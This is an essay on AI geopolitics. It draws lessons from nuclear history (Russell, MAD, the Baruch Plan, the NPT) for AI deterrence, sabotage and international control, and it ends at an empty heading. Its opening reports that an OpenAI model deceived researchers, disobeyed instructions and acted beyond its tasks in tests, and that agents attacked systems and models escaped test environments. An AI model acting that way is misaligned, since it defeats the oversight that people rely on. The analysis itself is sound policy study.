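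On 28 September OpenAI also confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

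Stuart Russell's prediction did not come true in this case. Sam Altman was still running OpenAI in December, and the company was still in the race. It had released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. Evidently, a leading company can pause for a couple of weeks and cancel a product without being ruined.

But OpenAI slowed down without leaving the race. The training pauses were short, customers kept their services, and the company launched three other models in the month it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. It also had selfish reasons to be careful. Its agents had attacked another company and OpenAI's own research systems, and few customers would want a model that deceives its users. The stronger form of Stuart Russell's claim remains untested, because no leading company has given up its position for the sake of everyone else's safety.

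There is also little sign that one company's restraint led others to follow. In August, Anthropic responded that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said of the two companies that "neither is stopping". Anthropic later paused non-essential training and froze some training environments, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training Again* (2026). But this came after its own models had escaped from test environments, so it was probably reacting to those accidents and not to OpenAI's example.

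Both companies now want someone to slow all developers down together. They signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which urges governments to help build tools that could slow automated AI development (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). In September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) committed OpenAI to seeking mandatory national safety requirements from Congress. On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reported a plan that would require every developer to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing agreed limits. The plan does not yet specify the limits or how a developer would pass the check.

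One would expect this from companies in an assurance game, who would hold back if they could be sure the others would too. One would also expect it from a company that has already paid for expensive safeguards and wants its competitors to pay for them as well. Either way, the companies need a government to make the rules binding. In September, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was "leading China by a lot". That is an odd reason, since a country with a long lead can slow down with less risk of being overtaken.

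## Holding a temporary lead: monopoly, deterrence and sabotage

A government that is ahead in AI can spend its lead on caution, or it can make demands while its rivals are still behind. Russell wanted the United States to make demands in the late 1940s, before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs. With AI in place of the bomb, his argument would go roughly like this:

1. One country leads in advanced AI, but its rivals will soon catch up.
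2. Once they do, catastrophe is likely, either through war or because somebody in the race loses control of a system.
3. While the lead lasts, the leader is strong enough to impose terms.
4. Rivals will accept the terms, or the leader can defeat them at far less cost than the later catastrophe.

The leader should therefore insist on international control while it can, and be ready to fight if rivals refuse.

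*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites Russell as an example of how fear of a rising rival can lead people to consider extreme measures. It describes him as "ordinarily a staunch pacifist" who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. But Russell was never an absolute pacifist, and what he proposed was an ultimatum. A government that copied him would start with a demand, and much would depend on whether its rivals could accept it.

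Russell also expected a war once both sides had the bomb, and so far none has come. An AI catastrophe could happen before rivals catch up, because a leader with no competitors could still lose control of its own system. A monopoly on advanced AI would make people safer only if the leader used the time to be careful.

### How far ahead the United States is

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, while the country's lead in AI is probably a few months, though estimates differ. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

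Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 contradicts this. According to Business Today (2026), it concluded that the gap between the US and China had "effectively closed" and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model was ahead by 2.7 per cent. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent in October, the smallest on record.

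A percentage gap in scores doesn't tell us how long a lead will last, because closing a 3 per cent gap could take a week or a year, depending on how fast scores are rising. Gaps in months are also hard to measure. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models at intervals and that two models seldom have exactly the same score. Suppose the leader releases a model that scores 100 in January and one that scores 110 in July, and the follower reaches 105 in September. The follower is eight months behind counting from the January model, or two counting from the July one. A straight line between the leader's two models passes 105 in April, which makes the gap five months.

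Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. Leading Chinese companies publish many of their models' weights, so this is some evidence that China did not fall further behind in 2026, though the figure does not compare countries directly. All these figures leave out models that companies have built but not released.

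The United States has a firmer advantage in compute, though its size is hard to quantify. China has fewer advanced chips, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports research showing that its supply is more vulnerable to disruption. The same newsletter cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, so Chinese developers have more chips than official sales show. A lead in compute should outlast a lead in models, because methods and weights spread much faster than chip factories.

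### What a few months are worth

In 1948 the United States was the only country with the bomb, but it still could not have kept the Red Army out of Western Europe. A government with an AI lead is further from decisive power than the United States was then, because it must first turn its faster research programme into weapons.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe two degrees of power that the leader in AI might gain. With "subnuclear dominance", the leader could wreck a rival's power grid with a cyberweapon or overwhelm its army with new drones, but the rival could still reply with nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", the leader could prevent that reply, for instance by tracking every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or by building a working missile defence. Only a strategic monopoly would let the leader dictate to China or Russia without putting its own cities at risk.

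*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a small lead could grow into a strategic monopoly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. A developer might run 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year.

If the leader is seven months ahead when its research speeds up tenfold, then by the time its rival reaches the same starting point, the leader will have made progress that would previously have taken 70 months. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". But the rival is still only seven months behind on the calendar, so the advantage shrinks if the leader's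 research slows or the rival steals its newer models.

There are good reasons to doubt that even a large lead in AI would be decisive. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of this debate, Delaney argues that superintelligence might struggle to disarm a nuclear power. Governments can keep their nuclear command systems off any network, and an attack that missed a few dozen warheads would fail. The Modern War Institute at West Point adds that AI would help navies not only find submarines but also hide them, for example by running underwater drones that imitate a submarine's signature.

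Factories also matter, because although a better AI model can design a better drone, someone still has to build it in large numbers. Ferguson lists drone manufacturing among the main sources of military power in the coming years, along with AI itself, training data and the ability to organise. He expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026, whereas a Pentagon plan from December 2025 aimed for 300,000 by 2027.

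Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also think that developers who ran an intelligence recursion at full speed would probably lose control of it. So the quickest way to make a short lead decisive is also one of the most likely ways to cause the catastrophe the lead was supposed to prevent. Russell's situation had no equivalent, because an American threat in 1946 might have started a war but didn't require the Americans to build something they could not control.

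### Setting terms for rivals

Amodei proposed something close to Russell's plan in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in AI, even if only a temporary one, by building quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition and taking the same deal. In October 1945 Russell had likewise wanted a confederation under American leadership to press the Soviet Union to join. Amodei offers more in return and doesn't set a deadline or threaten a war, but his coalition would still back the offer with military superiority.

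Hatz describes a milder version by Cullen O'Keefe called "Chips for Peace". Member states would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI widely and together restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to countries outside the agreement. By contrast, according to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has suggested a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence and gain a strategic monopoly.

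They reply that China would not simply let such a project succeed. They imagine it in a desert compound that would be easy to spot by satellite and hit with missiles. A large share of the best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. China would also be in danger whether the Americans kept control of their system or lost it.

Amodei's and O'Keefe's plans face a different difficulty, because the states that are behind have to find the terms tolerable. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue rivals can't be expected to find a proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. They think the nuclear powers could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after the United States and the Soviet Union had become vulnerable to each other. If they are right, Russell had the timing backwards, and a period when one country has a large lead is a bad time to seek an agreement.

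A leader also cannot easily make a credible promise of restraint. Delaney points out that once the United States had decisive power, nobody could hold it to a promise to leave China's government alone. He considers a technical remedy, in which developers would train the AI never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit, and China would have to trust the developers' account of how they had trained the AI.

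Delaney gives rough odds for what would happen if the United States tried to reach superintelligence alone. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power. If China did expect that, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would attack or sabotage American AI projects badly enough to delay them by six months or more. If that happened, he gives another 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these figures give about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen, and about a 17 per cent chance that the first two happen but the United States does not back down.

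These figures are one analyst's guesses and cover only China. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to attack, since it has little hope of competing in AI. Still, the figures show a weakness in applying Russell's argument to AI. Russell asked how Moscow would respond to an ultimatum, but a government trying to build superintelligence may provoke an attack before it makes any demand.

### Secrecy from Szilard to Los Alamos

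A lead lasts longer if rivals can't copy the work behind it. In 1933 Leo Szilard read that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and he soon had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. He spent much of the next seven years trying to keep such work out of print. Early in 1939 he asked colleagues in the United States and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris not to publish their measurements of the neutrons that fission releases. Joliot-Curie published anyway, and then the Americans did too.

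Szilard had more success in 1940, when American physicists agreed to withhold papers on fission. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the subject had vanished from American journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Katja Grace doubted that Szilard achieved much, but thought his efforts probably helped to establish later censorship and made physicists more aware of what their research could lead to.

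Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its guards, fences and censors. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. Toby Ord draws on this history when he warns that rivals would stay close behind even a well-guarded AI laboratory.

Ord may have understated the problem. Fuchs gave Moscow a design, but Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract plutonium. A thief who copies model weights has the finished system and only needs chips to run it. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as "remarkably lax". Stolen weights would reduce the American lead in models but not in compute, so a thief's country with far fewer chips would still be at a disadvantage because it could run fewer copies.

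### The withheld cryptographic weaknesses

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the American government first. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

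Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already confirmed a new and valid discovery affecting algorithms now in use. The centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels.

The companies have a better chance than Szilard had, because their secret has to last only until people have switched to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. Szilard had no defence to prepare in the meantime and could only hope that nobody else would do the same experiments.

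Still, the secret may not last that long. If two companies found the weaknesses independently, a third could too, and the companies acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs". Any rival can also infer from their announcement that there is something to find, much as Flyorov did from the missing papers. The announcement was hard to avoid, because people won't replace their encryption without a reason. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that confused even security experts and made the price of bitcoin plunge.

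For a while, two companies and a few governments knew of weaknesses in cryptography that everyone else was relying on. A government in that position could try to read its rivals' messages before they changed their systems. The companies and the American government are giving up much of that advantage by urging everyone to switch. They have good reason to, since their own networks depend on the same cryptography and they can't tell how soon somebody else will find the flaws. Being ahead in attacking shared systems is worth less to a country that relies heavily on them.

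### How second-strike forces made deterrence more stable

In January 1959, Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that deterrence depended on whether each side's weapons could survive an attack. If two countries each keep their bombers on a few airfields, either may be able to destroy the other's on the ground. In a crisis, both governments then fear losing their bombers and are tempted to use them first. Russell did not analyse this problem when he compared the Cold War to Chicken later that year.

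To see why, suppose that total destruction counts as a loss of 100. Let *F* be what a country loses if it strikes first, *S* what it loses if the enemy strikes first, and *q* the chance that the enemy will strike if it waits. If waiting costs nothing when no attack comes, striking first is the lesser evil when:

*F* < *q* × *S*

If a surprise attack would destroy nearly all the enemy's bombers, *F* might be 10 and *S* 100. A government that cared only about its own losses would then strike as soon as it thought an attack more than 10 per cent likely. If the enemy also had missiles hidden at sea, *F* might be 95, and the government would hold back unless it thought an attack more than 95 per cent likely. The enemy can make the same calculation, so each side has less reason to expect an attack, which also lowers *q*.

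The first American submarine armed with Polaris missiles went on patrol in November 1960. Second-strike forces are weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. When both sides have enough of them, the result is mutual assured destruction (MAD). A government whose submarines would survive an attack can also wait to see whether a radar warning is false, although for decades both superpowers kept land-based missiles ready to launch on warning.

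Under mutual assured destruction, a missile shield can weaken deterrence, because a country that could block the enemy's reply would have less to lose by attacking. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences. This left their own populations exposed, although many of their weapons could survive an attack.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

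Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as an AI counterpart to nuclear mutual assured destruction. They argue that a rival's rush towards superintelligence threatens a state's survival, because the rival could either lose control of the AI and endanger everyone or keep control and dominate everyone else. The state will therefore try to disable the project before it succeeds, and governments that expect this will see little point in racing.

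The threat is directed at bids for dominance, above all an intelligence recursion, and not at data centres that merely serve customers. The authors describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

- **Espionage.** Spies read developers' messages and get into their devices and buildings.
- **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or insiders corrupt training data or model weights, or make chips fail more often, so that the finished system disappoints. Training is unpredictable enough that the developers may blame bad luck.
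- **Open cyberattack.** Hackers shut down a data centre's cooling or the power station that supplies it.
- **Physical attack.** Missiles destroy the data centre or its power supply, though the authors think this would probably be unnecessary.
- **Wider hostilities.** The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that this kind of deterrence already exists, because AI projects are easy to spy on and sabotage. But they think states should work to maintain it by telling each other how they would escalate, building large data centres far from cities, and letting rivals check what the centres are doing. States should also agree not to fortify the centres, as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences. The authors want the standoff to last only until states have safer arrangements for developing superintelligence.

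An earlier proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky is closer to Russell's. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes his 2023 call in *Time* magazine for an international moratorium on frontier AI, whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Like Russell, Yudkowsky wanted an agreement backed by force, whereas under MAIM each state can act on its own judgement without any agreement.

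### Seeing the threat in time

Both Yudkowsky's plan and MAIM require a point in AI development that outsiders can recognise early enough to stop what comes next. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) doubts that outsiders could do this. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from new algorithms and better use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had needed far less money and hardware than its American competitors, and senior officials from two American administrations said it had surprised them.

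If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. It might also miss a real bid. A rival would also find it hard to tell whether spies were only monitoring its progress or stealing its work. American aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting fallout on paper filters, but the Modern War Institute doubts that there will be an equivalent way to detect the first superintelligence.

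The rule for striking first also applies to sabotage. If a cyberattack would harm the attacker by 5 on the same scale, and a rival's superintelligence would harm it by 100, sabotage is worthwhile once the rival seems more than 5 per cent likely to succeed. This low threshold makes the threat of sabotage easy to believe, but it also makes false alarms very dangerous. If intelligence agencies had a 5 per cent chance each year of wrongly reporting a bid for dominance, the chance of at least one such report over ten years would be about 40 per cent.

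Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence makes states spy on and misjudge each other with or without MAIM. Inspections and regular talks would reduce the errors. This is a fair answer to critics who assume that states would otherwise leave each other alone. But MAIM encourages states to act on their suspicions, which makes each error more harmful, and the inspections do not exist yet.

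A related problem is that AI development offers no clear red line. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that MAD works partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI research has no comparable event. Developers can gradually hand the work over to AI, and Delaney adds that a government could enlarge its training runs in steps so small that none seemed worth a war.

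Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a clear enough line, at least once a huge fleet of AI systems is designing the next generation by itself. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated, without specifying a threshold, that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is decent evidence that deterrence doesn't need an exact line, but a developer that slid gradually into a recursion might not think it had crossed one, whereas an attacker who blacked out a country would know what it had done.

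Dispersing AI projects could make them harder to stop. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some with several sites, and Delaney notes that a state under attack could spread its training over many places or move it underground. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and that the whole project would cost several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction. Their reply seems right for the largest training runs at present, but it will become less so if developers can do the same work with less compute.

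### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise perhaps the most damaging objection. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails.

A little algebra shows when the threat would work. Let winning the race be worth *V*, and let *s* be the chance that sabotage stops the project. Giving up is worth 0. Let *C* be what sabotage costs the builder beyond the project it would have given up anyway, such as wasted money. Continuing is then worth:

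(1 − *s*) × *V* − *s* × *C*

Continuing is the better choice unless *s* is above *V* / (*V* + *C*). If *V* is 10 and *C* is 1, sabotage has to succeed more than 91 per cent of the time to deter. If *C* is also 10, it has to succeed more than half the time. When *C* is close to zero, it has to be almost certain to succeed.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if it did not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose less dangerous research methods to avoid provoking an attack. This is reasonable, but slowing a rival achieves less than deterring it. To deter a determined rival, the attacker would have to make *C* large by hurting the rival in ways that go beyond the AI project, and such attacks are at the top of the ladder, where the risk of war is greatest.

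China has good reason to fear that escalation. No two nuclear powers have fought a major war with each other, and Delaney expects that the United States would retaliate fiercely for missile strikes on its soil. Cyberattacks are much more common and much less likely to start a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to develop better ones so that nobody needs to use missiles. But if the cyberattacks fail, the attacker has to choose between accepting the rival's superintelligence and taking far more dangerous action.

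### Stopping a weapon before it exists

The main difference between MAD and MAIM is that MAD deters governments from using weapons they already have, while MAIM has to stop them from building one. Under MAD, a government can keep its whole arsenal as long as it doesn't fire it. MAIM demands much more, because the government must give up the project itself and its rivals must keep checking that it has.

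Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two work differently, because MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison should worry supporters of MAIM, because sabotage delayed Iran's programme without ending it. Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Ferguson writes that Iran had reached the brink of being able to build a nuclear weapon by the early 2020s. Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. The United States considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

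Wohlstetter's argument also counts against MAIM. MAD became more stable as the weapons became harder to destroy, but MAIM requires AI projects to stay easy to destroy. A government that is close to success and expects an attack therefore has a reason to hurry or to disable its rival's project first. Arnold describes the spiral this could cause, in which each side attacks because it thinks the other is about to.

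Existing nuclear arsenals make an all-out attack less tempting, but they do not remove the pressure to sabotage. Leaving projects open to sabotage also conflicts with keeping them secure. Delaney notes that anyone who wants MAIM to work should avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into a project and reach it. But an intruder with enough access to corrupt a model's weights may also be able to copy them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want laboratories to protect their weights from terrorists and criminals while leaving them within reach of rival states, and it is not clear that any security system could do both. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December that they had tightened security around their most capable models. This should help keep the cryptographic weaknesses secret, but it also makes their projects harder for another state to sabotage.

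## International ownership and control: the Baruch Plan and its successors

If states police one another by sabotage, each decides for itself when a rival has gone too far. To avoid this, physicists and officials in the 1940s wanted an international body to own the dangerous parts of nuclear technology, so that no state would have a lead to defend or a rival's project to attack. The United States formally proposed such a body in June 1946, when it alone had the bomb. The proposal failed within months, and governments later limited the spread of nuclear weapons with a much more modest bargain.

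### Bohr's appeals and the Franck Report

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took the idea of international control to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt that August, about a year before the first nuclear test. He urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin negotiating. In a memorandum to Roosevelt he asked for a full exchange of scientific information, but he did not explain how anyone would check for cheating or dispose of weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study these years for lessons about AI. They write that Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but had only given him the idea that Bohr might be a security risk. Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, so the Western governments' silence lost them Moscow's trust and did not keep the project secret.

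At the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, went through the ways America might stay safe without an agreement and found all of them wanting:

- Secrecy would protect the country for a few years at most, because Soviet physicists already understood the basic science.
- Buying up the world's uranium would not work. The Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and would almost certainly find some of its own.
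- A larger arsenal would not prevent a surprise attack. Ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy the industry and most of the people in an area of 500 square miles, and an enemy who feared being outnumbered might strike first.
- Scattering America's cities and factories might make an attack pointless, but it would mean rebuilding the country.

The remaining option was an international agreement. Franck and his colleagues thought only mistrust could prevent one, since the Russians would also dread losing Moscow and Leningrad. They therefore wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island before considering its use on Japan. They also argued that even if an arms race was inevitable, America should delay its start, because the first explosion would show every other country that a bomb could work.

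Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the Nuclear Museum, an aide to Secretary of War Henry Stimson falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. The scientists were right about secrecy and uranium, but less convincing about mistrust, because a government might want the bomb for its own sake even if it trusted its rivals.

### An authority that would own the mines

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, had to decide what to propose to it. Byrnes had hoped that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to bargain with, but had found that it did not. He set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. A group of consultants led by Oppenheimer did most of the work, and the committee finished the Acheson–Lilienthal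 Report in March 1946.

The consultants believed that inspection alone would fail. The same mines and reactors can be used for power or for bombs, so an inspector would have to work out what the operators intended. The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, which would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and carry out every dangerous activity itself. Governments could still run power stations and laboratories under its licence.

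International ownership makes an inspector's job much simpler. If only the Authority may lawfully do dangerous work, inspectors do not have to guess the motives of anyone else they see doing it. The work itself is "an unambiguous danger signal", as the American delegate later put it in the speech reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The Authority would also do its own research on explosives, because people who had fallen behind the science might not recognise a new route to a bomb.

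A government could still seize the plants on its own territory. The consultants wanted to spread them around the world so that no country would have all of them if the Authority collapsed. The American delegate estimated that a country that seized a plant could make a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. So the scheme would have given other countries up to a year's warning, but it could not guarantee that they would use that time well.

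The consultants made at least one technical mistake. They expected the Authority to supply power stations with "denatured" material that nobody could use in a bomb, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that nuclear material cannot be denatured in this way.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a wealthy financier, to present the plan, largely because conservatives in Congress liked him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report and rewrote it. He presented his version to the UN commission on 14 June 1946, telling the delegates they had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead".

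Baruch's main addition was punishment for violations, which he wanted to be as immediate and certain as possible. He listed five offences, from possessing a bomb illegally to interfering with the Authority's work. Under the UN Charter, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could each veto any penalty. Because "the bomb does not wait upon debate", Baruch wanted to remove this veto in atomic matters.

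Baruch also weakened international ownership, though it is unclear by how much. Zaidi and Dafoe write that he left mining and refining to private industry, while in 1961 Russell described the plan as giving the Authority a monopoly of mining. Baruch's speech is vaguer than either account. He proposed that the Authority bring uranium and thorium "under its dominion", by methods that varied with the deposit, and interfere as little as possible with existing companies and state industries.

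The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan to ban the bomb outright.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The Authority owns them | The Authority controls them, by varying methods | States keep them |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| American bombs | The US hands them over in stages | The US disposes of them once controls work | The US destroys them within three months |
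| Violators | Other states see the violation and respond | Swift punishment with no veto | Each country punishes its own citizens |

Gromyko's plan was the kind of paper ban that Russell had dismissed in the Lords. It left enforcement to each country's own courts, so if Stalin had ordered a secret bomb, Soviet courts would have had to punish the people who built it. Historians think Moscow proposed the plan mainly as propaganda and did not expect Washington to accept it.

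The argument over the veto took up a great deal of time and mattered less than Baruch thought. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war. A veto at the UN could not stop them, so removing it, which Baruch had made a central demand, would have given the United States little. But the Soviet Union would have lost real protection, because the United States and its friends had a majority at the UN and could then have lawfully ordered an attack on it. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates praised Baruch's speech in public but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

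In December 1946 the commission voted for the American plan by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. No scheme could work without the Soviet Union, so the abstentions ended the plan in practice. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

### Why the plan failed

In the late 1940s Russell wanted to force Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan by threatening war. By 1961, when he published *Has Man a Future?*, he found the Soviet refusal easier to understand. He still praised the plan's "very great merits" and America's generosity, but he thought it gave the non-Communist powers a clear advantage, and that a government which could almost always be outvoted at the UN was bound to object. He wrote that amendments might have met this objection, but that the Soviet government refused even to discuss them.

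Russell had foreseen this difficulty. In November 1945 he told the Lords that the Russians felt, apparently rightly, that in any dispute they would be on one side and everybody else on the other, so it was no use expecting them "to submit to a majority". Seven months later, Baruch asked the Russians to accept majority decisions.

Wallace, like Einstein, objected to the order of the steps. The Soviet Union's two cards, he said, were that nobody knew how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. Baruch wanted a survey of uranium at the beginning, so Moscow would have shown its cards while the United States was still making bombs and could still withdraw. Any plan that worked in stages had to ask one side to take the first risk. Gromyko's timetable asked the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had a reliable way to see what the Soviet Union was doing.

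A more basic obstacle was the amount of access that inspectors needed. An agreement was possible only if the Soviet Union could safely allow enough access to convince the United States that nobody was hiding a bomb programme. In 1946, inspectors who could find a secret plant could also have given American bombers a list of targets. Access also posed a danger to the Soviet regime, as Einstein later pointed out. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any arrangement that would have satisfied both governments.

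Zaidi and Dafoe also doubt that either the American or the Soviet government wanted an agreement very much. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima. American officials valued their bombs as a counterweight to the Red Army, and many expected to keep the monopoly for years. By mid-1946 both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policy-making would probably not have saved the plan. They think it would have taken a much bigger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two superpowers of equal strength.

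This is probably right, though most of the evidence comes from the American side. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show Stalin and his foreign minister following the talks closely, though they may not have thought an agreement possible or desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If so, Stalin refused partly because he expected the Americans to keep their weapons, and nobody tested how he would have responded if they had started disarming first. Baruch's version gave him no reason to change his mind. Russell's hope that amendments might have been enough looks too optimistic, since they would have had to fix the voting, the order of the steps and the inspections.

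### The bargain that held

The next American proposal was much less ambitious. In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with other countries, a policy known as Atoms for Peace, and in 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they do not divert material to weapons, but it owns no mines and cannot punish violators.

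The IAEA's checks became far more important with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments signed in 1968 and which took effect in 1970. Five countries had tested nuclear weapons before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Under the treaty they could keep their weapons, but they had to promise not to help anyone else get them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return they got a recognised right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of help with it.

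The Non-Proliferation Treaty was an easier bargain than Baruch's because neither superpower had to give up anything it already had, and both gained if fewer countries had the bomb. But France and China stayed out until 1992, and both helped other countries work towards the bomb. France had earlier built Israel's Dimona reactor, and in the early 1980s China reportedly gave Pakistan a warhead design and enriched uranium.

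In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Sixty-three years later, nine countries have them. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The treaty only partly explains why so few countries have nuclear weapons, since countries such as West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection and had less need for bombs of their own. But regular inspections gave these countries' neighbours some assurance that they were not building bombs, which made it easier for everyone else to abstain.

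Its failures are also instructive:

- India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. India made the plutonium for its first test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.
- Iraq joined and then ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991.
- North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.
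- The five recognised nuclear powers still have their arsenals, though all of them have promised to negotiate towards disarmament, three of them more than half a century ago.

The IAEA can report violations to the UN Security Council, but any of the same five powers can veto a penalty, which is the weakness Baruch worried about. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, a member of the treaty, without the Council's authority, much as Wallace had said countries would. Even so, the treaty has lasted more than fifty years with weak penalties, so Baruch was wrong to think an agreement was worthless without certain punishment.

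### Institutions for AI

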